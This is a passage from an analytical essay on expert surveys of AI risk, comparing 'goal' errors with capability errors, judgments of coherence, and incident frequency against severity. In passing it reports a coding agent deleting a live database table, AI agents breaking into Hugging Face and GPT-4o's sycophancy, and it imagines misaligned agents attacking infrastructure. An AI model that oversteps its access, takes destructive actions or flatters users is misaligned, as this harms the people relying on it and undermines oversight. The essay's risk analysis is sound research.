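There is more reason to be cautious about the absolute numbers than about the comparison. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each risk was rated by people who specialise in it. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though their threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths rather than one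 million. On the other hand, the survey ended about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some participants might give higher numbers now.

### Whether an AI has a goal

The experts' written comments show that they interpreted category 7.1 differently. One argued that any harm would come from values that people had built into the model, since an AI has no goals of its own. Another thought no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. An expert with either view might rate 7.1 low and still expect a lot of harm from the behaviour that other experts put in that category.

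A third expert objected that this reads too much human psychology into the word "goal". The expert cited a social media story about a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent was presumably working through a checklist it had written for itself to complete a larger job, such as moving the data to a new system. The expert argued that deleting the table was a goal in the sense that matters, and that it conflicted with what people wanted. The damage might be a few thousand dollars at a small company, but deleting a table from an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem.

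If the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, it made a capability error. If it could tell that the data was live and deleted it anyway to complete the checklist, the case looks more like a goal error and fits 7.1 better. News reports seldom include enough detail to decide, so a classifier with a strict definition of a goal will put nearly all such incidents in 7.3, and one with a looser definition will move many of them to 7.1. The choice of definition could account for some of the imbalance in the incident counts.

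The classification of flattery is similarly confused. A comment the researchers chose to illustrate 7.3 attributes most failures of current systems to brittle behaviours, including sycophancy, that result from misgeneralisation. But the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o looked more like a goal error, and the definition of 7.1 explicitly includes goal misgeneralisation.

The experts also imagined different disasters. One expected many narrow agents, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms. That expert therefore gave less weight to extreme outcomes than someone who imagined a single superintelligence. Another expected AI systems by 2030 to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought a misaligned one could mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure before anyone detected the problem.

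### Judging coherence by eye

In a small, informal survey in 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, later a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked separate groups of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour seems to fit a single consistent set of goals. Asking for impressions avoided the question of whether a machine truly has goals. The things people judged more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein took this as a reason to doubt that a very intelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue one wrong goal.

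Using separate groups was sensible, because nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other. But the survey measured impressions and, unlike measurements of error incoherence, did not test behaviour. An ant may seem coherent mainly because people know only a few of the things it does, while anyone who has dealt with a large company has seen its departments work against each other.

Coherence judged this way is also a poor guide to how much harm something can do. A government with contradictory policies can still fight a war, and a company with quarrelling departments can pollute a river for decades. Both can do far more damage than an ant, however consistent the ant is. Their capacity for harm depends on whether they can sustain a harmful course of action for long enough, and they can do that while pursuing conflicting aims on nearly everything else.

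### Why frequency and severity can disagree

A rare kind of error can be more dangerous than a common one. Suppose capability errors cause 1,000 incidents a year at $100,000 each, while goal errors have a 1% chance each year of causing a single loss of $100 billion. Goal errors would then cost an average of $1 billion a year, compared with $100 million for capability errors, but in 99 years out of 100 the incident record would show no goal errors.

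Other parts of the MIT data show a similar gap between recorded incidents and experts' fears. The tracker has at most three incidents in any year for the whole socioeconomic and environmental domain. Yet for two risks in that domain, the experts put the chance of catastrophe under business as usual at 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competition between AI developers. Most recent incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks, yet the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. Some of this gap comes from what counts as an incident, because power can shift gradually without any event for a newspaper to report.

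Average severity can mislead as well. The experts' chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals, about 17%, is higher than the 12.8% they gave false information, but false information made the top five for average severity and 7.1 didn't. Two invented risks show how this can happen:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
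| Risk A | 15% | 20% | 28% | 20% | 17% | 3.04 |
| Risk B | 2% | 13% | 45% | 33% | 7% | 3.30 |

Risk B has the higher average because it almost always does some harm. But averaging gives the step from severe to catastrophic no more weight than the step from negligible to minor, even though it could mean hundreds of thousands of extra deaths. If a severe outcome means 100 deaths and a catastrophic one means a million, Risk A would kill about 170,000 people on average and Risk B about 70,000.

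Capability errors can still be dangerous. The experts gave 7.3 at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations in place. One expert described how this might happen if fragile AI components ran national infrastructure or defence systems that had no fallback. On the experts' scale, a failure that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died and the system had no wrong goal.
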